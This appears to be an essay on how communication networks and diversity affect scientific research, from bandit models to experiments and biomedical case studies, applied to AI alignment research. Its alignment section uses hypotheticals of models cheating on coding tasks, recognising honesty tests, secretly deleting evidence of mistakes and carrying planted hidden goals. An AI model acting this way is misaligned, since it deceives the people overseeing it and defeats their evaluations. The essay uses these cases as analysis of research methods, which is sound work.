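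A pause in AI development, such as those of 2026, gives researchers more time but doesn't necessarily favour the slower network. Suppose research continues during a six-month pause and the deadline cannot arrive until the pause ends. If both networks would still be working during the pause, it protects them equally and the comparison between them stays the same. It favours the slower network only if it comes after the faster one would have finished. If the pause also stops alignment researchers' experiments on the newest models, it may give them little extra time.

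People draw two opposite conclusions from short timelines. One is that the field should concentrate on whatever works on today's systems, because research that needs fifteen years won't help if the deadline is three years away. Kitcher's allocation model gives this some support. In the example with ten researchers and two methods, whose chances of being right were 0.6 and 0.4, the best split was five and five. If researchers have half as much time, so that each contributes half as much, the best split becomes six and four. With a tenth of the time it is nine and one, and with a twentieth all ten should work on the likelier method. When time is that short, ten people are too few to run into diminishing returns on one method, so there is no reason to assign anyone to the other.

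The other conclusion, that short timelines are a reason to hedge by slowing down, doesn't follow from the difficulty of repairing mistakes before a near deadline. A field that agrees on a false theory may discover its mistake and start again if it has fifty years, but it probably can't if it has three. However, a nearer deadline also makes the slower network less likely to finish in time. Suppose that any wrong consensus would come to light after some fixed number of rounds, and that both networks are right more than half the time. The deadline rule then implies that if the slower network isn't worth waiting for when the deadline is distant, it never becomes worth waiting for as the deadline gets closer.

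The argument for hedging is stronger if hedging means paying some people to work on a rival approach while everyone keeps sharing results, since this need not delay the main approach much. How many people should work on the rival depends on how confident the field is in the main approach. If the two methods in Kitcher's example are equally likely to be right, the best split is five people on each, however little time there is. If their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the less time there is, the more people should work on the likelier method. A short timeline therefore justifies concentrating only if somebody also knows which approach is better.

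In alignment this is hard to know, since a method that works on today's models might fail on much more capable ones. The early leaders in Lazer and Friedman's model are at least ahead on the same landscape they will be judged on. If the landscape changes before the deadline, an early lead is weaker evidence, and a field that concentrates on the leader takes a larger risk than the calculation with 0.6 and 0.4 suggests.

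Some approaches may also be too slow to produce anything before an early deadline, however many people work on them. Assigning people to them is a bet that the deadline is late, and the wide spread of forecasts is a reason for somebody to make that bet. A funder may not need to arrange this. Researchers who expect the deadline soon will tend to choose methods that produce results quickly, and those who expect it late can choose slower ones, each doing what she thinks best, like the agents in Zollman's model. Their choices would differ less if everyone came to trust the same forecast.

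## Whether rival groups can compare their results

Researchers working on different approaches can learn from one another only if they can tell when someone else has succeeded. Zollman's agents always can, so one agent's good results with the new treatment can eventually persuade the whole network. A period of diversity helps only if researchers can later settle on the better theory in this way.

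### What bandit models take for granted

The last step works because the agents choose between the same options, count the same event as a success, and agree on how probable each result is under each hypothesis. That agreement means a result changes everybody's odds by the same factor. These three conditions make up the assumption of commensurable outcomes.

Real groups may not consider the same options. If a laboratory has never considered mineral deficiency as a possible cause of the olive disease, it will take a successful fertiliser trial as evidence only that fertiliser is good for trees, which it already knew.

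Rival groups may also count different events as successes, as the olive laboratories did when half counted living trees and half tested the sap. Suppose the spray keeps 70 per cent of trees alive but clears the bacterium from only 30 per cent, while the fertiliser keeps 50 per cent alive and clears the bacterium from 60 per cent. The laboratories that count living trees will settle on the spray, those that test the sap will settle on the fertiliser, and more data will make both more certain. Bala and Goyal proved that everyone in a connected society ends up with the same expected payoff, but their proof doesn't cover this case, because the two groups want different payoffs.

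### The same result read in two ways

Groups that agree on the options and on what they want can still disagree about what a result shows. Suppose the leaves of sprayed trees turn yellow for a few days. One group thinks dying bacteria cause this, and expects yellowing with probability 0.6 if the spray works and 0.2 if it doesn't. The other thinks yellow leaves mean the disease is spreading, and expects them with probability 0.2 if the spray works and 0.6 if it doesn't. Both groups start with a probability of 0.5 that the spray works, then hear of three trials in which the leaves turned yellow.

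| Trials heard of | First group's probability that the spray works | Second group's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.964 | 0.036 |

Each trial multiplies the first group's odds by 3 and divides the second group's by 3, so after three trials the first group's odds are 27 to 1 in favour and the second's are 27 to 1 against. If the groups had shared nothing, they would still agree. Unlike in O'Connor and Weatherall's model, the disagreement doesn't come from distrust, since both groups accept that the leaves turned yellow.

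The groups move apart only when one has a likelihood ratio above 1 and the other has one below 1. If the second group thought that yellow leaves were 1.5 times as likely when the spray works, it would learn more slowly than the first but in the same direction, and ten trials would raise its credence that the spray works above 0.98.

Rival groups can also discuss how to read the evidence, and some modellers have added this to a bandit model in which every scientist sees all the data. Each scientist has her own estimate of how probable a result is if the hypothesis is true. After each experiment she averages her estimate with those of colleagues whose estimates and beliefs are close enough to hers. Over a middle range of tolerance for other people's estimates, larger experiments made it less likely that everyone reached the truth, the opposite of their effect in Zollman's model.

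Two scientists can draw opposite conclusions from the same results if one of them is wrong about how often a test comes out positive. For example, a test comes out positive 50 per cent of the time if a hypothesis is true and 70 per cent of the time if it is false. The hypothesis is true. One scientist knows both figures. Her colleague knows the second but thinks the first is 80 per cent. Half of the tests come out positive, which is closer to 70 per cent than to 80, so he takes the results as evidence against the hypothesis, while she takes them as evidence for it.

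If both start with a belief of 0.5 in the hypothesis, four tests take her to 0.59 and him to 0.37, while twenty take them to 0.85 and 0.06. Suppose they discuss methods only with people whose beliefs are within 0.3 of their own. They will then talk after four tests but not after twenty. If they talk and settle on the midpoint, 65 per cent, both will count an even split of results in favour of the hypothesis.

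Discussion works so well in the simulation partly because the scientists' interpretations of the evidence are scattered evenly around the correct one, so averaging them tends to bring people closer to it. In a field where most people have learned the same wrong interpretation, averaging would spread the mistake. The modellers suggest conferences on how to interpret the evidence rather than smaller studies, which have other drawbacks.

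### What Kitcher's and Strevens's scientists have to know

The researchers in Kitcher's and Strevens's models, unlike those in Zollman's, have to know how many people work on each project and how much another person would add. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011), Muldoon and Weisberg argue that real scientists seldom know either.

Their doubts about the second matter more for rival frameworks. They argue that a project's basic assumptions are either sound or faulty, so phlogiston chemists never had any chance of finding the real principles of chemical reactions. A probability between 0 and 1 must then express somebody's bet. Large communities are unlikely to agree on their bets in advance, and when the concepts are new, they have little past experience to help them agree.

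To test how much this matters, Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists choosing between two equally valuable projects, one of which needs more people. With N people, a project succeeds with probability

P = K / (1 + e^(−rN))

where K is its greatest possible chance of success and r is how easy it is. The true values of r were 0.02 for the harder project and 0.03 for the easier, which makes the best split about 292 people on the harder project and 208 on the easier. Each scientist then got her own estimates of r, drawn at random around the true values. When the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.005, 1 per cent of the scientists ended up on the wrong project. At 0.01 it was 2.5 per cent, and at 0.02 it was 7 per cent. Too many people chose the easier project each time.

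Muldoon and Weisberg call a standard deviation of 0.02 considerable, but it is an enormous disagreement. Unless the simulation excluded negative estimates, about one scientist in six believed that adding people to the harder project would lower its chance of success. A large community seems to cope fairly well with such disagreement, as long as some scientists overestimate and others underestimate. Small communities did worse. With 50 scientists, about 17 per cent were on the wrong project even when the estimates differed least.

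Not knowing what others were doing did more damage. Muldoon and Weisberg placed the scientists at random on a surface where distance stands for difficulty of communication, and let each one see only colleagues within a set radius. When the radius was 12 units or less, most of them worked on the easier project, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. At a radius of 6, a scientist sees about 46 of her 499 colleagues. She therefore thinks both projects are short of people, and in that case one more person adds more to the easier one.

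This would probably be worse in a divided field, because people mostly know about work that resembles their own, so the sample they see is biased as well as small. But everyone in these simulations still agrees on what it would mean for a project to succeed.

### Sharing predictions and sharing confidence

Groups may also observe different parts of the world. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulate this in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, using the phlogiston and oxygen theories of combustion, which Kitcher and Kuhn also discussed. The phlogiston theory predicts that a burning solid loses mass, while the oxygen theory predicts that it gains mass. In the simulation, the solid gains mass, and both theories predict the same average uptake of gas.

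Each agent has a degree of confidence in each theory, and estimates of how much gas and mass will change if that theory is right. When a new observation arrives, she first updates her confidence in each theory according to how probable it made that observation, then adjusts the theory's estimates to fit. She can therefore make the phlogiston theory fit a gain in mass and still become less confident in it because it had predicted a loss.

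Eight agents observed only gas uptake and eight observed only the change in mass. They shared their estimates under each theory, giving 95 per cent of the weight to their own group and 5 per cent to the other. The mass observers came to favour oxygen and the gas observers came to favour phlogiston, although the groups communicated throughout. When the agents also shared how confident they were in each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

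Estimates alone were not enough because a mass observer's message amounts to "if the phlogiston theory is right, solids gain this much mass". It omits that the theory originally predicted a loss. The gas observers receive an already repaired version of the theory and cannot tell how badly the original failed.

The gas observers' preference for phlogiston is odd, since both theories predict the same average gas uptake. It probably arose because the strengths that Hallgren and colleagues gave to the causal links make the phlogiston theory's initial prediction of gas uptake slightly more precise, with a variance of 0.82 against 0.86, and the scoring favours the more precise of two predictions that are right on average. The gas observers thus had almost no evidence either way and drifted towards the wrong theory. Having so little evidence also made them easy to persuade. The mass observers' confidence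 was enough to do so with a weight of only about a thousandth in a gas observer's log odds in each round.

In another experiment, 24 agents saw solids lose mass for 80 rounds before the solids began to gain mass. From then on, four agents saw everything clearly and the other twenty got only faint evidence about gas and mass. The twenty became almost certain of the oxygen theory when agents shared their confidence, but otherwise had not got that far after 600 rounds. Sharing only estimates made them slower to accept oxygen than no communication, although their predictions improved a little. Presumably the four kept supplying corrected estimates for the phlogiston theory, so that theory failed less often in the twenty's own observations.

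This suggests that groups in fragmented fields should report which theory they now favour and how strongly, as well as their findings. But in this experiment the confident agents are right, because they see more. If the four had been confident and wrong, the twenty would probably have followed them just as readily, since confidence is much harder to check than a measurement.

Hallgren and colleagues list other limits. They supply both theories in advance, and the agents neither invent new theories nor choose their experiments. Both theories stay available throughout, so the simulation can't show whether it helps to keep a theory that is losing. The agents also agree on which theory is which and what every quantity means, so the model leaves out groups with incompatible vocabularies.

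### Kuhn on theories without a common measure

Kuhn thought that rival groups with no common standard for comparing their results were common in the history of science, and he called their theories incommensurable. The word comes from geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, supporters of such theories disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Many people at first rejected Newton's physics because it didn't explain why bodies attract one another, which followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected of any theory of motion. After physicists accepted Newton's theory, they stopped treating the cause of this attraction as a legitimate question, until general relativity answered it.

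Words also change their meaning. Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. Two astronomers could agree on every observation and still disagree about whether a new claim about planets was true.

Kuhn called some rival theories incommensurable, and critics took him to mean that nobody can rationally compare them. He repeatedly denied this, arguing that scientists can still weigh such theories by shared values such as accuracy and scope. Feyerabend also called some theories incommensurable, but thought an experiment could decide between them. He held that "temperature" meant different things in classical thermodynamics and kinetic theory, but that Perrin's measurements of drifting particles could still count against classical thermodynamics.

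### What alignment researchers count as progress

In AI alignment, the term "inner alignment" resembles "planet" in this respect. Evan Hubinger and his co-authors introduced it for systems that learn in training to search for ways to achieve a goal of their own. Inner alignment is the problem of making that goal match the training goal. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training goal that captures what the designers want. Other researchers adopted both terms and changed their meanings.

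Suppose engineers train a warehouse robot to take parcels to the loading bay, which has a yellow lamp over it in every training warehouse. In a new warehouse, the lamp hangs over the canteen, and the robot efficiently delivers every parcel to the canteen.

Hubinger would call this a failure of inner alignment only if the robot contains a search process that aims at the lamp. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, has used the term for behaviour, so he would call it a failure of inner alignment whatever is going on inside the robot. John Wentworth, who works on theories of agency, would disagree, provided that training found the best behaviour for the training warehouses. He would blame the combination of training goal and training data, which he counts as outer alignment. Paul Christiano would start instead by looking for a method that works when a few mistakes cannot do serious harm.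 Misdelivered parcels are such a case, because engineers can correct the robot and carry on training.

Suppose the engineers retrain the robot in a hundred varied warehouses, and it then delivers correctly in every new one they try. Shah, Wentworth and Hubinger can all accept the delivery records and still disagree about whether this is progress on inner alignment. It is progress under Shah's definition. Under Wentworth's, the engineers have improved the training data, which is a different problem. Under Hubinger's, nobody can tell yet, because that would require finding out what goal the robot has learned, if it has one.

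Some researchers reject the problem that others are trying to solve. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* argues that aligning a system precisely to a grading procedure is "unnecessary, very hard, and anti-natural". On this view, a system's training score is a tool for shaping it and need not describe what people want from it. The essay objects to some ways of dividing the problem into inner and outer parts more than others. But it gives little reason to care if a new technique made systems follow their graders more closely, a result that would please researchers who want to align systems to a robust grader. Newton's followers similarly stopped asking for something their opponents thought essential.

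The broader frameworks in the field differ in the same way. Suppose a new training method cuts the share of programming tasks on which a model cheats from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. Researchers who test behaviour try to measure how often systems misbehave in situations the researchers have constructed, so they would count this as progress if the situations were varied enough.

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. They make progress when an explanation correctly predicts the effect of altering part of the network. They would want to know whether the model has lost its tendency to cheat or has learned to recognise the tests.

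Researchers in scalable oversight study how people can supervise systems whose work they can't check unaided. They count it as progress when a person or a weaker model, with the right help, correctly judges a stronger model's work. They would ask who detected the cheating, because the 1 per cent includes only the cases that somebody caught.

People who develop formal theories of agency want definitions and theorems that will still hold for systems far more capable than today's. Even a low percentage measured on one current model has little bearing on whether they will.

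### Results that all of them could accept

A good result seems to divide these groups more than a bad one. Suppose a model gets a perfect score on a long honesty test. One researcher thinks an honest model would do this with probability 0.9 and a dishonest one with probability 0.3. Another thinks honest models make occasional slips, while a dishonest model that recognised the test would make none, so she reverses the two probabilities. If both started with a probability of 0.5 that the model is honest, they are now at 0.75 and 0.25, as far apart as the olive growers after one trial.

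Now suppose the model is told that nobody is watching and deletes the evidence of its own mistake. Both researchers think an honest model would do this about 1 per cent of the time. The first thinks a dishonest model would do it 30 per cent of the time, and the second thinks 50 per cent. If both start with a probability of 0.5 that the model is honest, the first drops to about 0.03 and the second to about 0.02. Their disagreement about how dishonest models behave makes little difference here.

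Rival groups can probably agree on failures before they agree on successes. If a method was supposed to prevent some behaviour and a model shows it anyway, the method's supporters have to accept the result by their own standard. But a failure shows only that one method was not enough, not which of the others is closest to working.

Researchers can get a shared measure of success by setting a task whose answer somebody already knows. One team trains a model to pursue a hidden goal, and other teams try to discover it using any method. Interpretability researchers and behavioural testers can both enter, and everybody can see who was right. A theorist may object that a goal planted on purpose is easier to find than one that arises by accident in a more capable system. The test ranks methods only on this task, so the groups still have to argue about how closely the task resembles the real problem.

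Groups could also write down their likelihoods before an experiment. If one group's likelihood ratio for the expected result is above 1 and the other's is below 1, they know the experiment won't settle their dispute and can look for a different one before running it. Feyerabend required useful rival theories to disagree about something testable, and this applies the same requirement to rival groups. The groups need enough shared vocabulary to describe the outcome, but not a shared theory of it.

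If two groups can't find such an experiment, Zollman's reason for separating them for a time no longer applies, because they could share all their data afterwards and still disagree. A funder who waits for one of them to win may wait forever. She can instead judge both by a standard of her own, or keep both on the grounds that they do different jobs, as Chang does with his systems of chemistry. An AI developer has less freedom, because it has to decide whether a system is safe enough before releasing it. If the answer depends on the framework, the developer must either choose between the frameworks or wait until the system is safe enough under all of them.

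## What experiments and the history of science show

Experimenters can avoid the problem of rival standards by scoring everyone on one scale and paying people for high scores. They can then change who sees whose results while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with a real research field.

### Groups that search for the best solution

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, asked people to guess numbers. Each guess earned a score, which the guesser's neighbours in the network also saw. Members of a group tended to converge on similar guesses even when a different one would have scored just as well. In two further experiments, networks of local cliques did better on problems that needed broad exploration, while networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less.

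Winter Mason and Duncan Watts got a different result in 2012. They ran 256 online sessions in which groups of 16 people searched a map of a desert for oil. In each of 15 rounds, each player chose a place to drill and saw where three neighbours had drilled and how much they had earned. The maps were designed to reward exploration, so Mason and Watts expected networks that spread information slowly to have a good chance of doing well. But groups earned more on average when the paths between their members were shorter. The better-connected groups were also slightly more likely to find the richest field, though Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf (2014), in *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving*, point out that this difference was not statistically significant.

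Everybody had three neighbours, so every network had 24 links and a density of 0.2. Mason and Watts therefore tested whether the speed at which news travels matters when the number of links is fixed. Zollman's claim is mainly about the number of links, so their result counts less against his model than against the general idea that slow networks search better.

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) built a task that required combining ideas. They asked 144 students, in groups of six, to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients at a time. Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures produced a new ingredient, A1 or B1. A1 led to A2 and then A3, and B1 led to B2 and then B3. To get any further, a player needed both A3 and B3.

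Each player had 72 trials. In half the groups, everyone saw all five colleagues' mixtures after every trial. The other groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 trials each player saw only their partner's work. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three trials before returning to their original pair.

| | Found A3 | Found B3 | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected groups (12) | 6 | 4 | 0 |
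| Partly connected groups (12) | 11 | 8 | 7 |

If the two arrangements were equally good, a difference as large as seven to none would occur less than once in 200 experiments. The fully connected groups scored better early on, then stopped improving, producing their best remedy after 35 trials on average. When someone found a useful new ingredient, the others adopted it within two trials almost 70 per cent of the time, so the whole group followed whichever path it found first. Going back to try the other path would have lowered its scores for a while.

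Separation did not always produce diversity. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had taken the same path, so visitors had nothing new to bring. About this many groups would match by chance, since three pairs choosing at random would all take the same path a quarter of the time, or in three of twelve groups.

Derex and Boyd designed the task so that diversity would help, by requiring that A3 and B3 be combined. They also let visitors learn a remedy just by looking at it, so the isolated pairs lost no knowledge. They expect small isolated groups outside the laboratory to lose skills and innovate more slowly, as the groups of ten did in Derex's later simulations.

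*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports an experiment with a task closer to research. In it, 180 people with training in statistics chose which variables to put in a predictive model. One problem was to predict a large company's weekly sales from 14 possible variables, which allow 16,384 models. In each round, a participant could add or remove one variable, or copy somebody else's model.

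Brackbill and Centola ran eight trials. In each, two groups of ten (twenty in the last trial) worked on the same problem from the same starting points. One group was fully connected. Members of the other were arranged in a ring network and saw only the work of their four nearest neighbours, though with ten people such a network still has a density of 0.44.

After the first round, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69 per cent better than in the ring groups, because 64 per cent of their members had immediately copied the best one available. By the end, the ring group's best model and average model were both better than the fully connected group's in all eight trials. Four of the ring groups found the best possible model, and none of the fully connected groups did. If the network made no difference, the chance of all eight trials favouring the same network would be 1 in 128.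 People in both kinds of group explored equally often, but those on the ring explored from different starting points and tried 36 per cent more distinct models.

The experiment's rules favoured this outcome to some extent. If a new model was worse, the computer put the participant back on the old one, so nobody could accept a loss now for a gain later. The fully connected participants also saw only the four best models in their group, while those on the ring saw their neighbours' models, good or bad. Some of the crowding may come from showing people only the leaders. Brackbill and Centola say they were studying settings with strong pressure to improve at every step. A researcher who needs a publishable result each year fits that description better than one with a ten-year grant.

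### Why the results conflict

Derex and Boyd attribute the conflicting results to differences in how easily a group can leave a mediocre solution. A player on a poor oil field could drill anywhere on the map in the next round, and one lucky hole was enough to show everybody a better field. In the remedy game, a player who left the A path had to start near the bottom of the B path. The data scientists could change only one variable at a time unless they copied someone. Sparse or partly connected groups did better in the two tasks where leaving a mediocre solution was hard.

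Herrmann and colleagues think that whether a less connected network does better depends on the difficulty of the problem. They reran Lazer and Friedman's simulation with 100 agents making 20 yes-or-no choices, and varied how many other choices affected the value of each one, from none to all 19. They compared a line of agents with a complete network, and counted how often at least one agent found the best solution. The line did better only on problems of intermediate difficulty. On easy problems both networks usually succeeded, and on the hardest ones copying didn't help in either. They found the same pattern when agents looked for the shortest route through up to 20 cities.

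Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the oil maps were too easy or too hard for the network to matter. This may explain why Mason and Watts found no clear difference in who discovered the richest field, but not why the better-connected groups earned more. Earnings add up over every round, so an early lead raises them, and in the same experiment one network can do better on earnings while another does better on discovery.

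People may also copy less eagerly than simulated agents. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) mentions noisy copying, which preserves enough diversity for fast communication to help on balance. This fits Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations, where the better network depended on whom the agents copied. Scientists are probably slow copiers, since adopting another laboratory's method can require new equipment and a year of training. If so, a fully connected field is in less danger of crowding than Brackbill and Centola's participants, who could copy a model with a click.

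Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* lists Mason and Watts's study among experiments in which limiting information sometimes helped, but Mason and Watts reported the opposite. Zollman's broader conclusion, that diversity helps with difficult problems, does not depend on their study. A group can be both diverse and well connected, as Bernstein and colleagues' intermittently connected groups partly were.

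Studies of ordinary working teams, by contrast, tend to link denser networks to better performance. *Patterns of ties in problem-solving networks and their dynamic properties* cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies of teams with 3 to 15 members, which found a modest positive relationship between the density of ties and performance. Other studies found that moderate density was best, and some found no relationship. These studies compare existing teams, so success may have produced the ties, since people like to talk to colleagues when a project is going well. Brackbill and Centola similarly object that such studies cannot isolate the effect of the network itself.

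The same review mentions laboratory work suggesting that clustering encourages people to look for new facts but discourages them from looking for new solutions. A close-knit group might therefore be better at collecting evidence about a disease but worse at thinking of new explanations for it.

### Groups that share opinions

In the experiments above, people look for something better than what they have. In others, they estimate a quantity, and researchers test whether talking improves the estimate. Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson (2015), in *The kind of group you want to belong to*, compared a complete network with a small-world network, in which most links are local and a few reach across the group. The small-world network produced better estimates.

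They explain this with an equation that relates the accuracy of a group to the accuracy of its members. In its squared form,

(group's average estimate − truth)² = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the group's average

The last term measures diversity. Suppose an olive tree is 100 years old and three people guess 80, 100 and 150. Their average guess is 110, so the group's squared error is 100. The members' average squared error is about 967 and their diversity is about 867. If they then talk and all agree on 120, the members become more accurate on average, as their average squared error falls to 400. But their diversity falls to zero, so the group becomes less accurate and its squared error rises to 400.

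Communication helps a group when it improves the members' individual accuracy by more than it reduces their diversity. Jönsson and colleagues looked for networks that do this, and the small world came closer than the complete network. According to Zollman, one of their experiments contradicts a standard model in which people average their neighbours' opinions, since that model ranks the complete network among the best. Participants in such experiments don't choose what to investigate, so the experiments don't test Zollman's 2007 concern that a theory may stop producing evidence because nobody is working on it.

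People can also mislead one another when they see only what others decide. In experiments on information cascades, each person privately draws a few marbles from a bag and guesses aloud whether red or blue is more common in it. Suppose everyone draws three, the first person says red, and the second has drawn two blue and one red. The first must have drawn at least two red, so at least three of the six marbles are red, and the second has reason to say red too. The third person then learns almost nothing about the second's marbles from her guess, and one early draw can determine all the later guesses. Zollman reports that laboratory groups do waste information in this way, and that they do better when someone ignores the others and trusts her own marbles. They would do better still if everyone showed their marbles. The mistake happens because people know too little about each other's evidence,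 so these experiments don't support cutting links between scientists who publish their data.

### Evidence from biomedical research

Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans (2019) compared roughly 51,000 published claims about how drugs affect genes with the results of a large programme of automated experiments. A typical claim is that a certain chemical lowers the activity of a certain gene. They counted a claim as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction. Claims from a single paper replicated 19 per cent more often than chance would predict, and claims supported by several papers replicated about 45 per cent more often than chance.

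In centralised communities, the same authors appear on many of the papers and use similar methods. Among the roughly 2,500 claims with at least two published findings, those from centralised communities replicated less often than those from communities with more independent teams and more varied methods. One possible reason is that papers that share a method also share its errors. If a flaw in a method makes it give the wrong answer a fifth of the time, three papers that use it will all be wrong a fifth of the time, whereas three papers using unrelated methods with the same error rate will all be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

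The comparison is observational, so some of the difference may come from the subject matter. Centralised communities may form around effects that are hard to measure, or that appear only in cells the automated experiments did not use. The study measures shared authors and the variety of methods, but not how much the teams read each other's work. Independent teams can read everything and still do their own experiments, so the result supports working independently more than it supports not knowing what others have found.

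Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) had a better way of ruling out other causes. They studied subfields of the life sciences after the deaths of 452 eminent researchers who were still active, and compared them with subfields whose leading researcher lived. These deaths mostly had nothing to do with the state of the subfield, so a change afterwards is probably an effect of the death.

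After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published less in the subfield. People who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more, and their papers drew on different earlier literature and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and his co-authors infer that outsiders hesitate to challenge a leader who is still alive.

This finding concerns which approaches people pursue. Outsiders could read the star's papers both before and after she died, so something other than a lack of information probably kept them out, such as the expectation that her circle would judge their work harshly. A death may also free grant money and journal space, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much intimidation mattered. Citations measure influence, and an influential new approach can still be wrong. Still, Kitcher's prize-seekers move to a neglected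 method as soon as its prospects justify it, while these outsiders apparently waited until the star had died.

*Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, a study of 28,504 biomedical subfields, seems at first to support the opposite advice. The researchers placed papers in a "scientific space" based on their keywords and a "social space" based on their authors' collaborations, then measured how far each subfield's papers were from the papers that cited them. Subfields cited mostly from nearby were more likely to have a sudden collapse in attention, defined as a two-year fall in citations among the most extreme 0.5%.

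For example, an early paper by Piero Anversa's group on regenerating the heart with bone marrow cells drew a great deal of attention, but others could not replicate it and interest fell sharply. A paper on using the immune system against cancer attracted less notice at first but spread more widely, and was part of the work that led to a Nobel Prize in 2018. More than 80 per cent of the subfields that collapsed were still receiving new grants long afterwards.

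Here fragmentation means few links between a subfield and the rest of science, and it is associated with bad outcomes. But scientists elsewhere may ignore an idea because they can tell it is weak, in which case limited diffusion is an early sign of the problem and more contact would not have helped. Falling citations also do not prove that a finding was false, since people stop citing work that has become common knowledge or been replaced by a better technique. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* also finds that collapse was more likely where elite scientists produced a larger share of the papers, which agrees with Danchev et al. The two studies are compatible if a field does best with many independent teams whose work outsiders read and test. Neither finds a benefit from hiding results.

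### The peptic ulcer story

Zollman's example of too much communication is research on peptic ulcers. Nineteenth-century doctors had seen bacteria in ulcers, and early in the twentieth century some researchers blamed bacteria while others blamed excess acid. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria living there. On the usual account, researchers concluded that the earlier sightings were contamination and studied acid instead for almost thirty years.

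Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Australia, saw it clearly with a silver stain, and he and Barry Marshall argued that it caused ulcers. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium, and his stomach became inflamed. He and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005, and doctors now treat many ulcers with antibiotics.

The story fits Zollman's model well. Doctors learned nothing about bacteria from treating acid, and if fewer people had heard of Palmer's result, some might have kept looking for them.

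Bartosz Radomski, Dunja Šešelja and Kim Naumann (2021) tested this account with a computer analysis of what researchers had written about the causes of ulcers in the decade before Palmer's paper. They found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory, so Palmer's study can't have been the reason they did. They conclude that the case does not illustrate the harm of a free flow of information, and add that other historical examples of such harm may be hard to find.

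A defender of Zollman could reply that earlier negative results had spread too fast in the same way. The analysis does not rule this out, because published articles show when people gave up a theory better than they show why. But the defender would then have to identify those results and who heard of them. Palmer's mistake also came from his stain, and isolated laboratories using the same stain would have repeated it. A second laboratory with a different stain could have corrected it even if everyone had read Palmer's paper immediately. The case therefore illustrates the value of varied methods at least as well as it illustrates the value of fewer links.

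### What a direct test would need

The experiments show that people converge on early solutions when it is easy to copy and hard to go back, and that some separation can prevent this. They don't test Zollman's mechanism, in which unlucky results make a good theory look bad, because a player who tried the best solution in the remedy game or the modelling competition saw its true score at once.

A direct test would ask groups of six people to choose between two treatments with uncertain results. Members of dense groups would see everyone's results, while members of sparse groups would see only those of two neighbours. If the sparse groups chose correctly 90 per cent of the time and the dense groups 80 per cent, about the widest gap in Zollman's networks of six, an experimenter would need roughly 200 groups of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5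 per cent level. That is about 2,400 people, more than thirteen times as many as Brackbill and Centola recruited. Detecting a gap between 97 and 99 per cent would take about 9,000 people.

Longer separation is harder to study in experiments. Participants who meet for an hour have no careers to protect and no reason to distrust the other groups, and the experimenter tells them what counts as success. Such experiments cannot show whether groups that have spent years apart, with different ideas of what they are trying to achieve, would recognise each other's best results.

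## Whether AI research agents explore as widely as separate human groups

Brackbill and Centola's ring groups found better models largely because their members explored from different starting points. A company can now set up many research groups by running copies of one AI model instead of hiring people, but the copies may all start from the same point and make the same mistakes.

### Ten groups that share a mistake

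Research groups can all be wrong together, as can biomedical papers that share a method. If each of ten groups studying the olive disease has a 30 per cent chance of reaching the wrong conclusion, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 6 in a million (0.3¹⁰) when their mistakes are independent, and 30 per cent when they always err together.

Most real fields fall somewhere in between. Suppose a common cause, such as a textbook or a faulty stain, gives all ten groups the same answer in some share of cases, and the groups err independently in the rest.

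| How often a common cause gives all ten the same answer | Chance that all ten are wrong | Number of independent groups that would protect as well |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.0006 per cent | 10 |
| 1 per cent of cases | 0.3 per cent | about 5 |
| 10 per cent of cases | 3 per cent | about 3 |
| Half of cases | 15 per cent | between 1 and 2 |
| Always | 30 per cent | 1 |

If a common cause operates in 10 per cent of cases, adding a hundred more groups won't bring the chance below 3 per cent. Cutting the links between the groups won't either, as the example of the ulcer researchers' stain showed.

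AI can become a common cause when human scientists all take advice from the same system, or when copies of one system do the research themselves.

### When everyone takes the same advice

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulate communities of 100 research teams that take advice from AI. Each team makes 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to do its research. A team developing a drug, for example, might decide which software to use for predicting a molecule's properties and how to recruit patients. In the main setting, the value of each decision depends on nine others. AI can advise on the ten decisions classed as computational.

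In each round, a team has a 10 per cent chance of copying the whole strategy of the most successful team it is linked to. Otherwise it either changes one decision within its own expertise or asks the AI. It keeps a change only if its overall results improve.

The simplest AI finds the best-performing team in the community and recommends that team's ten computational decisions to everyone who asks. The team is much like Bala and Goyal's royal family, whose results everybody sees. This AI reduced the diversity of strategies by 25 per cent on average.

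The loss of diversity harmed only some communities. When at least eight in ten of the dependencies lay within one half of the problem (each decision counts as depending on itself), moderate use of the AI improved the final results. At seven in ten or fewer, the AI helped little at best and did harm when teams used it heavily. If the leading team's software assumes that patients will get the drug by injection, a team designing a tablet gains nothing by copying it. That team rejects the AI's advice but loses a round it could have spent exploring.
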